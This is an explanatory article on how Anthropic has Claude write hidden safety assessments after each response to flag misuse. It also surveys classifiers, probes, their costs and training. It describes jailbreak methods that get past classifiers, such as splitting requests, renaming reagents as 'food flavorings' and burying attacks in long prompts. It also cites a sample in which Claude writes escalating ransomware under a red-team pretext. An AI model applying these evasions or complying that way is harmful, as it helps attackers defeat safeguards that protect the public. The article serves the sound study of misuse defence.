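# Claude's self-assessment: how Anthropic has its model flag misuse in its own conversations

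## How Anthropic looked for misuse before self-assessment

Self-assessment is a monitoring technique in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a short safety report on a conversation right after each of its responses, for Anthropic's own use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, introduced the technique on Anthropic's Safeguards Blog on 16 October 2026. Anthropic had been running it since June.

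Misuse means people using a model for harmful ends such as fraud, hacking or making child abuse material. It does not include harm that a model does without anyone asking for it. Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out what people may and may not do with Claude, and the company already had several ways of enforcing it before introducing self-assessment. Anthropic uses them together, assuming that each will sometimes fail, an approach known as defence in depth.

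### From refusal to human review

The first safeguard against misuse is Claude's own training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how safeguards staff and training teams decide together which requests the model should decline, such as those for malicious code, and which sensitive subjects, such as self-harm, it should discuss with care instead of refusing outright. These refusals require no extra computation when the model runs, but they can be bypassed by a jailbreak, an input crafted to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. An attacker might phrase the request as a riddle, or scatter its words through a file of computer code and ask the model to piece them together. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran jailbreak attempts against a Claude model with no other protection, and it refused only 14% of them. Because these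 attempts were designed to get past refusals, the figure doesn't show how often Claude refuses plainly worded requests.

Anthropic runs classifiers to catch what gets through. These automated systems label a conversation as harmful or harmless, or by type of harm. Some work in real time, checking the request as it comes in and the answer as the model generates it, and can stop the answer partway.

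Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also offers the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has classifiers to detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's outputs in bulk to train a competing model. At launch, when a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

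Anthropic knew that some of those sessions would be harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to fire on a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. Most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one particular behaviour. If the classifiers' boundary sat at the edge of the dangerous material, a jailbreak that got slightly past it would yield something dangerous. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets past the boundary usually reaches only requests that would have been harmless anyway. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

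Anthropic trains the classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity use. They should block everything in the worst category, which includes ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. They should also block exploit development and penetration testing, even though security professionals do both every day, because a classifier cannot determine who is asking or what authorisation they have. A large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is also blocked because of the safety margin. Debugging and log analysis should pass, and it is an error if the classifiers block them.

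Anthropic changed the margin twice in Fable 5's first two months. Three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic suspended access for everybody. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raised more false alarms in routine coding. The second change made the biology safeguards less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten rulebook and a retrained classifier cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% in the company's testing. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5,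 and the classifier still flags requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Blocking works on one exchange at a time, so it misses some misuse that is visible only across many exchanges. For example, a propaganda operation may consist of thousands of posts that each look like ordinary copywriting. Offline monitoring checks conversations after Claude has responded, without interrupting the user, and can look across a whole account. In 2025, Anthropic described one such method, hierarchical summarisation, in which a system summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of account-level misuse. Analysts also compare an account's activity with typical usage and follow hacker forums and social media for hints of what to look for.

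All of this requires stored conversations, and some customers don't want Anthropic to keep theirs. With Fable 5, the company began to require that all traffic be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported a later compromise, a public beta that looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stay in the customer's own cloud.

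In the last step, Anthropic's staff investigate patterns of violations, and the company may then warn a user or close the account. Its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so reviewers can see only a small fraction of the traffic, and much of an automated detector's value depends on how well it selects that fraction. Other developers take a similar approach. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, covers training methods, monitoring and access control at frontier developers, along with the filtering of training data and testing before release.

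### What classifiers catch, miss and cost

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 harmful conversations and 100 of 10,000 harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%, but 100 of its 180 flags are wrong. If misuse were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. Neither number means much alone, because moving the threshold for flagging a conversation easily improves one and makes the other worse.

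The simplest detector to set up is a prompted classifier, a general language model that is given the written policies and judges a conversation against them without special training. Developers can change what it looks for just by editing the instructions. But it has to read the entire conversation from scratch, and Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service.

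A fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually a smaller one, with extra training for classification. Sharma and colleagues began with prompted classifiers and moved to fine-tuned ones, partly to reduce computation and partly because training let them fix specific weaknesses. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permitted explaining school chemistry but restricted explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate example requests and answers for each category, then translated and paraphrased the examples, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's input. Another uses the answer so far to estimate, at every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops it if the score crosses a threshold.

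With these classifiers, the system refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in the test where Claude alone had refused 14%. It also used 23.7% more computing and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues had invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype for prizes of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours. But that prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be deployed, so the result does not directly apply to the leaner version.

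Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced the successful attacks to the two classifiers working separately. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by splitting it into harmless-looking fragments. They could also get a harmful answer past the output classifier by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", because that classifier read only the answer. The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The older design had let through 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier let through two in 226,000. The rate roughly halved, though two attacks are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

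Reading everything twice is still expensive, and a probe avoids it. As a language model processes text it produces, for each token, a long list of numbers called activations, which encode what the model has made of the text up to that point. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the words. The monitored model has already computed them, so the only added work is the probe's own. In its most basic form the probe multiplies each token's activations $x_j$ by a learned set of weights $w$ and averages over the $n$ tokens:

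$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

One harmful sentence in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens hardly shifts the average. In the tests that Kramár and colleagues ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the basic probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. They then built a probe that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. The table compares both probes with a prompted classifier. All the figures are error rates, so lower is better.

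| Type of error | Basic probe | Windowed probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks woven into a story by another AI model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

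The windowed probe performed about as well as the language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It did worse on disguised attacks and on attacks that escalate over a conversation, where understanding the text should matter most. No detector in the comparison did well on everything, though a newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025, would probably do better as a prompted classifier.

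The usual approach is to combine them. Kramár and colleagues used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier. Their system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier had. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar arrangement in Claude Opus 5, where a probe checks every request and a second trained model judges whatever the probe flags.

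However little a fine-tuned classifier or a probe costs to run, somebody has to decide in advance what it should look for and collect or generate examples. Sharma's and Cunningham's systems cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the main tests of the Gemini probes cover cyberattacks. Fable 5's cyber classifiers leave out fraud and scams by design, so detecting those would need another system. No classifier exists for harms that nobody has thought of yet, which Anthropic calls emergent harms.

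### Why Anthropic wanted more

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. The model had carried out most of the operation by itself. Zhang and colleagues begin their argument for self-assessment with this episode.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published on 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks and influence campaigns to surveillance, scams and weapons development. By then, the method documented the previous November had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals, and anyone can download public software that reproduces much of it. One Russian espionage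 group, which targeted more than 20 organisations, used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. In another case, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Some attackers used stolen AI access keys, one of them for roughly three weeks. This makes account-level monitoring harder because the traffic appears under an innocent customer's name.

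Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are. Apart from one instance of distillation, none involved Fable 5 or a Mythos-class model. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's explanation is the safeguards on those models. That may well be right, but a threat report can only include misuse that somebody detected, so poor detection could also explain why so few cases involved the newest models.

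Zhang and colleagues argue that monitoring has to improve as models do, because gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy make each new model more useful to attackers. A separate classifier, typically smaller than the model it monitors, doesn't improve when that model does.

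## What happens after each Claude response

With self-assessment, the model that has just answered the user also judges the conversation. Anthropic uses self-assessment on Fable 5 and on every Claude model released since.

### One exchange, step by step

The user sends a message, and Claude reads the conversation so far and responds as usual. Real-time classifiers may stop the response partway, but self-assessment plays no part in that decision because it starts only when the response is complete.

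The system then adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues give "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation" as an illustration, so the real wording may differ. Claude responds with its assessment in JSON, a plain-text format with labelled fields that other software can read. The system records the assessment under whatever data policy applies, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and the system leaves both out of the text Claude reads when the user next writes.

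Leaving the assessment out of the conversation history is enough to erase it for Claude, because a language model has no memory between turns. Each time the user writes, the model receives the whole conversation again from the beginning. *A model remembers nothing* (Batitskaia, 2026) illustrates this by showing that any developer can insert replies the model never gave into the history, and the model will continue as though it had written them. Self-assessment does the reverse by omitting text that Claude did write.

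Claude can flag a conversation and then go on helping the user in the next turn as if it hadn't, because the flag doesn't appear in anything it reads. A conversation with ten responses gets ten assessments. Each one covers the whole conversation up to that point and is made without knowledge of the earlier assessments. A request that looked innocent in the third turn can count as part of something harmful in the eighth, once later requests have made its purpose clear.

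凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's own samples that follows this pattern. The user mentions a company red-team exercise, in which staff attack their own employer's systems to test them, and asks for a Python script that encrypts a folder. Claude writes it. The user then asks for the script to delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers on the network, and Claude adds all of that. The hidden instruction is the fifth message in the conversation and the assessment is the sixth. The assessment classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that Claude did not refuse, and assigns a priority of 10, the top of the scale. In a second sample Claude refused, and the assessment still flagged the conversation, with a priority of 5. These samples illustrate the format and don't show how often Fable 5 would really write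 ransomware.

### What the assessment contains

Zhang and colleagues list five pieces of information:

- whether the user asked for anything potentially harmful, for example something the Usage Policy forbids
- the type of harm
- a score for how urgently a person should review the conversation
- whether Claude turned the request down
- one sentence giving the reason for the assessment

The first field concerns the request, so a conversation can be flagged even if Claude gave no help. A separate field records whether Claude refused, because someone who asks for ransomware and is turned down may still be worth knowing about but has not obtained any from Claude. "Potentially harmful" also covers more than violations of the Usage Policy, which Zhang and colleagues mention only as an example. The priority score helps Anthropic decide which conversations its staff should look at, and a score of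 7 or more counts as high priority.

Here is an illustration, in which both the conversation and the assessment are invented. A user asks Claude for a friendly text message telling customers that a parcel is waiting for them, and Claude writes one. The user then asks for a version that demands a small redelivery fee and links to an imitation of the postal service's website, where people will enter their card numbers. The user also wants thirty rewordings that spam filters won't recognise. Claude supplies everything. The assessment might read:

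```json
{
  "flagged": true,
  "harm_type": "fraud and scams",
  "priority": 8,
  "refused": false,
  "explanation": "User requested texts impersonating a postal service to collect card numbers, with variants to evade spam filters."
}
```

If the user had run a bakery and asked only for the first message, the assessment would have been much shorter:

```json
{"flagged": false}
```

The shorter form explains how an assessment can take only about 10 output tokens, the published figure, when a one-sentence explanation alone usually takes more. One of the Phoenix articles describes the 10 tokens as an average. The other reports that Claude returns only the "flagged" field, set to false, when it sees no risk, and writes the fuller version when it does. Neither article connects these two facts, but they are consistent. For example, if the short form takes 8 tokens, the full form takes 70, and Claude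 flags 3% of conversations, the average is just under 10.

If this is right, Claude writes explanations only for the conversations it flags. When it wrongly passes a harmful conversation, staff have no written reasoning to examine to find out why. When Claude does flag a conversation, it may explain its verdict only after giving it. A model writes from left to right, so if the fields come in the order Zhang and colleagues list them, the verdict comes before the one-sentence explanation. In that case, the explanation may accurately describe what led to the verdict, but Claude didn't work through it first.

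### The KV cache

The KV cache, a feature of how language models run, makes it practical for Anthropic to do this after every response. "KV" stands for keys and values, which are part of a mechanism called attention.

A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose each token it has to take account of all the tokens before it. For every token, the model takes the activations $x_j$ and computes three further lists of numbers, known as the query, the key and the value:

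$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The tables of weights $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed once training ends. To process token $i$, the model compares that token's query with the key of each token up to and including $i$. The better the match, the more weight $a_{ij}$ token $j$ gets. The model then adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

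Here $d$ is the length of each key. In the sentence "The keys that she left in the car were gone", a model processing "were" might put a lot of weight on "keys" and little on "car". Large models repeat this calculation in many layers.

The sums run only over tokens up to $i$, so later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Once the model has computed a token's key and value, they never change. The system therefore stores them in the KV cache and looks them up when the model needs them again, instead of recomputing them.

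Lockwood (2026), in *What are KV caches really?*, divides a model's work into two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens it has been given in parallel, while the user waits for the answer to begin. In decode, it writes the answer, which takes a separate run of the model for each token. This is why Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, as 凤凰网's *全球程序员都在给Anthropic白送钱！官方终于看不下去了* (2026) explains in a summary of the company's advice to programmers on saving money.

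When Claude finishes a response, the cache already covers the conversation. The system then only has to prefill the added instruction, which is ten to twenty tokens long, and decode the assessment.

Self-assessment saves compute by reusing Claude's cache of the conversation. A separate classifier couldn't do this, because the cached keys and values are computed with Claude's own weights. The instruction has to come at the end, because text inserted before the conversation would change the activations of every token after it and make the cache useless. This rules out the usual setup for a prompted classifier, which puts the written policies before the conversation. Anthropic could put the policies after the conversation, but then Claude would have to process thousands of extra tokens each time. Instead, Anthropic trains Claude to apply the policies without having them in its context.

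Anthropic asks for the assessment immediately, while the conversation is still cached. After the cache expires, a developer who returns to the conversation pays full price for Claude to read it again.

Zhang and colleagues credit earlier work on models that monitor their own behaviour, including a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on monitors that use cached text.

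### A worked example

Suppose a 20,000-token conversation ends with a 1,000-token message and a 1,000-token response. Suppose also that a separate classifier costs as much per token as Claude, reads a 5,000-token policy and gives its verdict in 10 tokens, while self-assessment takes a 20-token instruction and a 10-token assessment. Price is a rough proxy for compute, so each output token counts as five input tokens.

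| | Separate classifier | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tokens read | 5,000 | 0 |
| Conversation tokens read from scratch | 20,000 | 0 |
| Instruction tokens read | 0 | 20 |
| Output tokens written | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost, in input tokens | 25,050 | 70 |

The separate classifier uses about 360 times as many units as self-assessment. Leaving cached text aside, the turn used 6,000 units (1,000 for the message and 5,000 for the response). Self-assessment adds 1.2% to that, and the separate classifier adds more than 400%.

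Two of these assumptions favour self-assessment. One is that using cached text takes no computation, although the model must still compare the query of every new token with all 20,000 stored keys. Developers pay about a tenth of the normal price to have Claude condense a conversation that is still in the cache. If using cached text also cost Anthropic a tenth as much as reading it afresh, the self-assessment would come to 2,070 units, and the separate classifier would be only 12 times as expensive. But Diogo (2026), in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, argues that rereading cached text costs the provider close to nothing, whatever it charges. Anthropic's measurements support this, because at a tenth of the normal price the assessment would add roughly a quarter to the cost of this turn, far more than Anthropic found.

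The other generous assumption is that the separate classifier has no cache. With one, it could process the policy once, since the policy is the same for every conversation, and read only the 2,000 new tokens after each turn. It would then use 2,050 units of compute, about a third of what the turn itself uses. If it were also a smaller model, using a tenth of Claude's compute per token, it would add about 3%. Anthropic would then have to hold a second cache in memory for each open conversation, and a small model would be doing the judging. Still, much of the 360-fold gap comes from comparing self-assessment with a capable classifier that has no cache.

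### What it costs in practice

Measured on real traffic, self-assessment adds less than 2% to the compute Anthropic uses to run its models, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). Anthropic doesn't bill users for the extra tokens, and the assessment doesn't delay the start of a response.

The percentage must vary a good deal from one conversation to another, because an assessment of a harmless conversation is about the same length however long the conversation is. By the calculation above, a 50-token question with a 50-token answer takes 300 units, so an assessment that takes 70 would add 23%. The same assessment would add very little to a long programming session with thousands of tokens in every turn. The overall figure is low partly because much of the compute goes to long exchanges.

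*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O’Shei, 2026) lists savings in both time and compute as advantages, since Anthropic doesn't have to send the transcript to a separate moderation model. But this monitoring happens after the user has the answer, so a few seconds make little difference. The saving in compute matters more because it lets Anthropic check every response instead of a sample.

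The same Phoenix article contrasts the 2% with the share of compute used by separate classifiers, which it reports can be nearly a quarter of a system's total. It cites no source for that figure, which is almost certainly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported for their pair of classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025.

Classifiers have become much cheaper since then. *claude 4 you safety and alignment*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate for the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude 4 to guard against bioweapons misuse. They probably added around 4% to the cost of running the model, and plausibly more like 10%, though this was an informed guess rather than a measurement. The later two-stage system from Cunningham and colleagues needed a fortieth of the compute of their exchange classifier. The two-stage system would add about 0.6%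 to the cost of running the model if the exchange classifier cost about as much to run as the 2025 pair, or 1.2% if it cost twice as much.

So self-assessment probably uses no less compute than the best specialised classifiers, and a probe on its own uses far less than either. The comparison with "nearly a quarter" is accurate for early 2025, but by late 2026 it overstates self-assessment's advantage. For its 2%, Anthropic gets broader coverage. Self-assessment covers the whole Usage Policy and gives a reason when it flags something, while the system from Cunningham and colleagues covers only a few types of weapon. But unlike the specialised systems, self-assessment can't stop a harmful response.

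### Exempting authorised work

Because the instruction is ordinary text, Anthropic can add to it, for example with an allowlist of what is permitted in a particular session. If a security team is authorised to look for vulnerabilities in a particular program, Anthropic can name that program in the instruction and say that research on it is acceptable. Claude should then not flag work that matches the description, but should still flag attacks on anything else.

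Suppose a team has permission to test an open-source video player, and one of its engineers asks Claude for a malformed video file that makes the player crash and run the engineer's code. Claude might well flag this as exploit development without the allowlist, but should assess it as harmless with the allowlist in place. If the engineer then asks for help getting into a hospital's network, Claude should flag that request, even in the same session, because the exemption doesn't cover it.

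An allowlist identifies who has authorisation, which Fable 5's cyber classifiers cannot determine. Anyone can claim authorisation in the conversation, including attackers, and Anthropic's ransomware sample received a priority of 10 despite mentioning a red-team exercise. An allowlist is more reliable than such claims because it is part of the instruction, which the user can't see or edit.

Developers could add the same exemption to a prompted classifier's instructions. A probe has no instructions, so its developers would have to retrain it or have other software discard its flags afterwards. Discarding flags is cruder, because software that ignored every cyber flag from the team's account would also miss the request about the hospital.

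Phoenix reports that Claude applies allowlists with high accuracy, but gives no figure. Cases near the edge of an exemption are the most likely to cause trouble. A flaw in the video player may also exist in other programs that share its code, and an exploit written to demonstrate the flaw would work just as well against a stranger's computer. If the exemption names only the software, Claude can't tell from it whether such an exploit is research or an attack. Someone who took over the team's account could also work on the named target without being flagged, though a narrow exemption would limit what they gained.

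The allowlist also applies only to the assessment. Real-time classifiers operate independently of it, so an exempt team could still have a request blocked or passed to a less capable model.

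## How Claude is trained to assess conversations

Claude's context does not include the policies during self-assessment, so Claude has to know beforehand what counts as misuse and how to report it. According to Phoenix, Anthropic teaches Claude this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, Claude learns to reproduce finished assessments. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own and the training system scores them.

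### Learning from a stronger model

A teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, writes the finished assessments. In April 2026 Anthropic described it as the company's most capable model to date, with much higher scores than Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. The teacher reads the full policies and applies them to each training conversation. Claude then learns to produce the same assessments from only the conversation and the short instruction.

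Researchers call this distillation. Fable 5's classifiers are partly meant to stop competitors from doing this with Claude's outputs, but here both models belong to Anthropic.

Training the policies into Claude makes them harder to change than they would be in a prompted classifier. To add a new rule, Anthropic would have to get new assessments from the teacher and retrain Claude, unless the rule were short enough to go in the instruction, as an allowlist does.

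### Keeping Claude from imitating the misuse

The training conversations include requests for things like ransomware and, where Claude complied, the ransomware itself. If Anthropic trained Claude on the whole text in the usual way, Claude would learn to write such material as well as assess it.

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss is a number that measures how badly it predicted, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Loss masking means leaving some tokens out of that number. For self-assessment, Anthropic counts only the tokens of the assessment:

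$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, including the user's messages, Claude's responses and the instruction. $A$ is the set of token positions in the assessment, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The term $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or more.

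Suppose the teacher's assessment has "true" in the "flagged" field. If Claude gave "true" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. If Claude gave it 0.01, the token adds 4.61, and training changes the weights much more. A line of the ransomware script adds nothing to the loss, whatever probability Claude gave it, so training doesn't directly push Claude towards writing it.

Some masking is normal in fine-tuning. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives the conventional formula, which sets the loss on the prompt to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the assistant's reply and doesn't need to predict the user's question. But this masking still includes everything the assistant wrote in the loss, including any harmful help Claude gave in these conversations, so Anthropic also masks Claude's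 response to the user.

Masked text still affects what Claude learns, because Claude reads it before writing the assessment. Training can change how Claude internally represents a request for ransomware if the change helps it predict the teacher's verdict. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested whether a model can learn to recognise harmful text this way without becoming more likely to write it. They continued training OLMo 1B, a small open model, on about 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They trained one version normally on all the text and another with the loss masked on sentences that a classifier rated as toxic or possibly toxic.

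The researchers then had each version continue 2,000 prompts and measured how toxic the continuations were. To measure recognition, they trained probes on each model's activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The normally trained version produced much more toxic text than the others. The masked version recognised toxic comments better than the normally trained one, without the rise in toxic output. A version that saw only the harmless Reddit sentences got no better at recognising toxicity, which suggests that a model has to see harmful material to learn to spot it.

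Wang and colleagues also tried penalising the model for giving toxic tokens a high probability. This worsened its predictions of harmless Reddit text, while masking did not. A similar penalty could do more damage to Claude, since most lines in a ransomware script are ordinary file handling that programmers also need for legitimate work.

OLMo 1B is much smaller than Claude, and insults are very different from malware, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how well it works at Anthropic's scale. *Surprise Masking* (2026), which uses the technique to protect private data, adds that masking offers no formal guarantee because the model can still see the masked tokens. Claude also uses the same weights to answer users and to assess conversations, so training on assessments might change its answers in ways that loss masking doesn't prevent. For example, it might make Claude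 more suspicious of users.

### Scoring Claude's own assessments

Supervised fine-tuning gives every token of the assessment the same weight, although some matter far more than others. Suppose an assessment has one token for the verdict and forty for the explanation. Giving the correct verdict a probability of only 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while giving each token of the teacher's explanation a probability of 0.8 adds 8.9 in total. Training then mostly pushes Claude to match the teacher's phrasing, even though it has only an even chance of giving the correct verdict.

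Reinforcement learning lets Anthropic reward the parts it cares about. Claude writes a complete assessment, the training system scores it, and the weights change so that high-scoring assessments become more likely. Phoenix lists six things that count towards the score:

- whether the format is valid
- whether the flag is correct
- whether the category of harm is correct
- whether the subcategory is correct
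- whether Claude reported correctly that it had refused or complied
- how far the priority score is from the teacher's

The format matters because a missing bracket could make the assessment unreadable to other software. Phoenix mentions the teacher only with regard to the priority score, but the correct flag and categories presumably come from the teacher too.

In the invented parcel scam from earlier, Claude wrote text messages designed to steal card numbers. The table shows how Claude's assessment of that conversation could be scored out of 1 during training. The weights are also invented, since Phoenix gives none. The priority score earns full marks if it matches the teacher's and loses a tenth of those marks for each point of difference.

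| Component | Teacher | Claude | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | yes | yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flag | true | true | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Category | fraud and scams | fraud and scams | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Subcategory | phishing | fake online shop | 0.10 | 0 |
| Refused | false | false | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Priority | 8 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.105 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.855 |

If Claude had written only `{"flagged": false}`, it would have scored 0.10, all for the format. Training would therefore push Claude strongly towards flagging the scam, and less strongly towards choosing the right subcategory and priority.

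Under these weights, the priority error lowers Claude's score by only 0.045. The error would matter more in real use, because a priority of 5 is below the high-priority threshold of 7. Anthropic could give priority more weight, or add a penalty when Claude's rating falls on the wrong side of 7.

None of the six components covers the one-sentence explanation. Claude learns to write explanations from the teacher's examples in the first stage, but the second stage would not penalize a misleading explanation attached to the right verdict.

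The training data must presumably contain a much larger share of misuse than real traffic does. If only one training conversation in a thousand involved misuse, Claude could be right 99.9% of the time by always answering "false".

### Harms missing from the training data

Claude might learn to recognise only the kinds of misuse in the teacher's examples. To check this, Anthropic removed the examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested Claude on the kind it had left out. Phoenix reports that recall barely fell. For fraud it ranged from 80% to over 90%, whereas a detector that had only memorised its training categories would have missed most cases.

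Claude seems to apply a general understanding of harm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly treats misuse detection as one general ability to tell harmful content from harmless content, however convoluted the wording. Its benchmark for misuse detectors, BELLS, is based on this assumption, and the specialised commercial detectors tested on it performed poorly.

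Other classifiers show the same ability, with exceptions. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), researchers removed four randomly chosen topics from a safety classifier's training data. The classifier did about as well as before on three of them, but its accuracy on copyright violations dropped to 62.2%. One likely reason is that a request for the full text of a novel doesn't sound malicious, so training on other kinds of harm does little to help a classifier recognize it. By contrast, fraud and hacking both often involve deceiving someone to get a password, so a model trained without fraud examples could still have learned about phishing from the cyberattack examples.

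Phoenix doesn't report a false-positive rate for Anthropic's experiment. If Claude had become quicker to flag anything unfamiliar, its recall on fraud would have held up, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

The bigger limitation is that Anthropic removed fraud and hacking only from the assessment examples. Claude had already read a great deal about both in pretraining, the first phase of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text, and it had also learned to refuse requests for malicious code. The experiment shows that Claude can assess harms it knows about without example assessments of them, so Anthropic doesn't need examples of every kind of misuse. But it can't show whether Claude would recognise a harm that appeared in none of its training. A kind of misuse invented after Claude's pretraining data ends would be a better test, and the unfamiliar misuse that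 self-assessment has found in real traffic comes closer to that.

Recognising that something is harmful is also easier than recognising that it is new. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from lists of known harms and asked models whether a piece of unsafe content belonged to one of the remaining categories or to none. The paper's own model, trained for the task, did better than the others, but most models still struggled. Claude could likewise flag a new kind of misuse but file it under the nearest familiar category, where staff would have less reason to notice that it was new.

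### What the teacher gets wrong

Anthropic reportedly acknowledges that Claude inherits the teacher's blind spots. Suppose the teacher, Mythos Preview, regularly fails to flag requests for listings for nonexistent flats because each one reads like normal advertising copy. These conversations enter the training data with "flagged" set to false, and supervised fine-tuning teaches Claude to write "false" as well. If the teacher also supplies the reference flags in reinforcement learning, Claude loses points whenever it rightly flags one of these conversations, and it could learn to ignore a scam it would otherwise have recognised. Likewise, if the teacher is too quick to flag crime fiction, Claude will learn to flag it too.

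How many of its teacher's errors a student model inherits seems to depend on the task. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately, and that the imbalance grows as the student relies more on the teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce in physics experiments. The distilled models picked up some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added.

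These findings are compatible if the teachers made different kinds of errors. When a teacher makes random errors, its correct answers to similar cases outnumber them, and the student can learn the right pattern. When a teacher consistently gets the same kind of case wrong, the student learns the error as though it were part of the policy. Physicists can also train a model on known answers and compare it with the distilled one. For misuse, the closest thing to known answers is careful human judgement, which is slow to collect and hard to obtain for conversations nobody has flagged.

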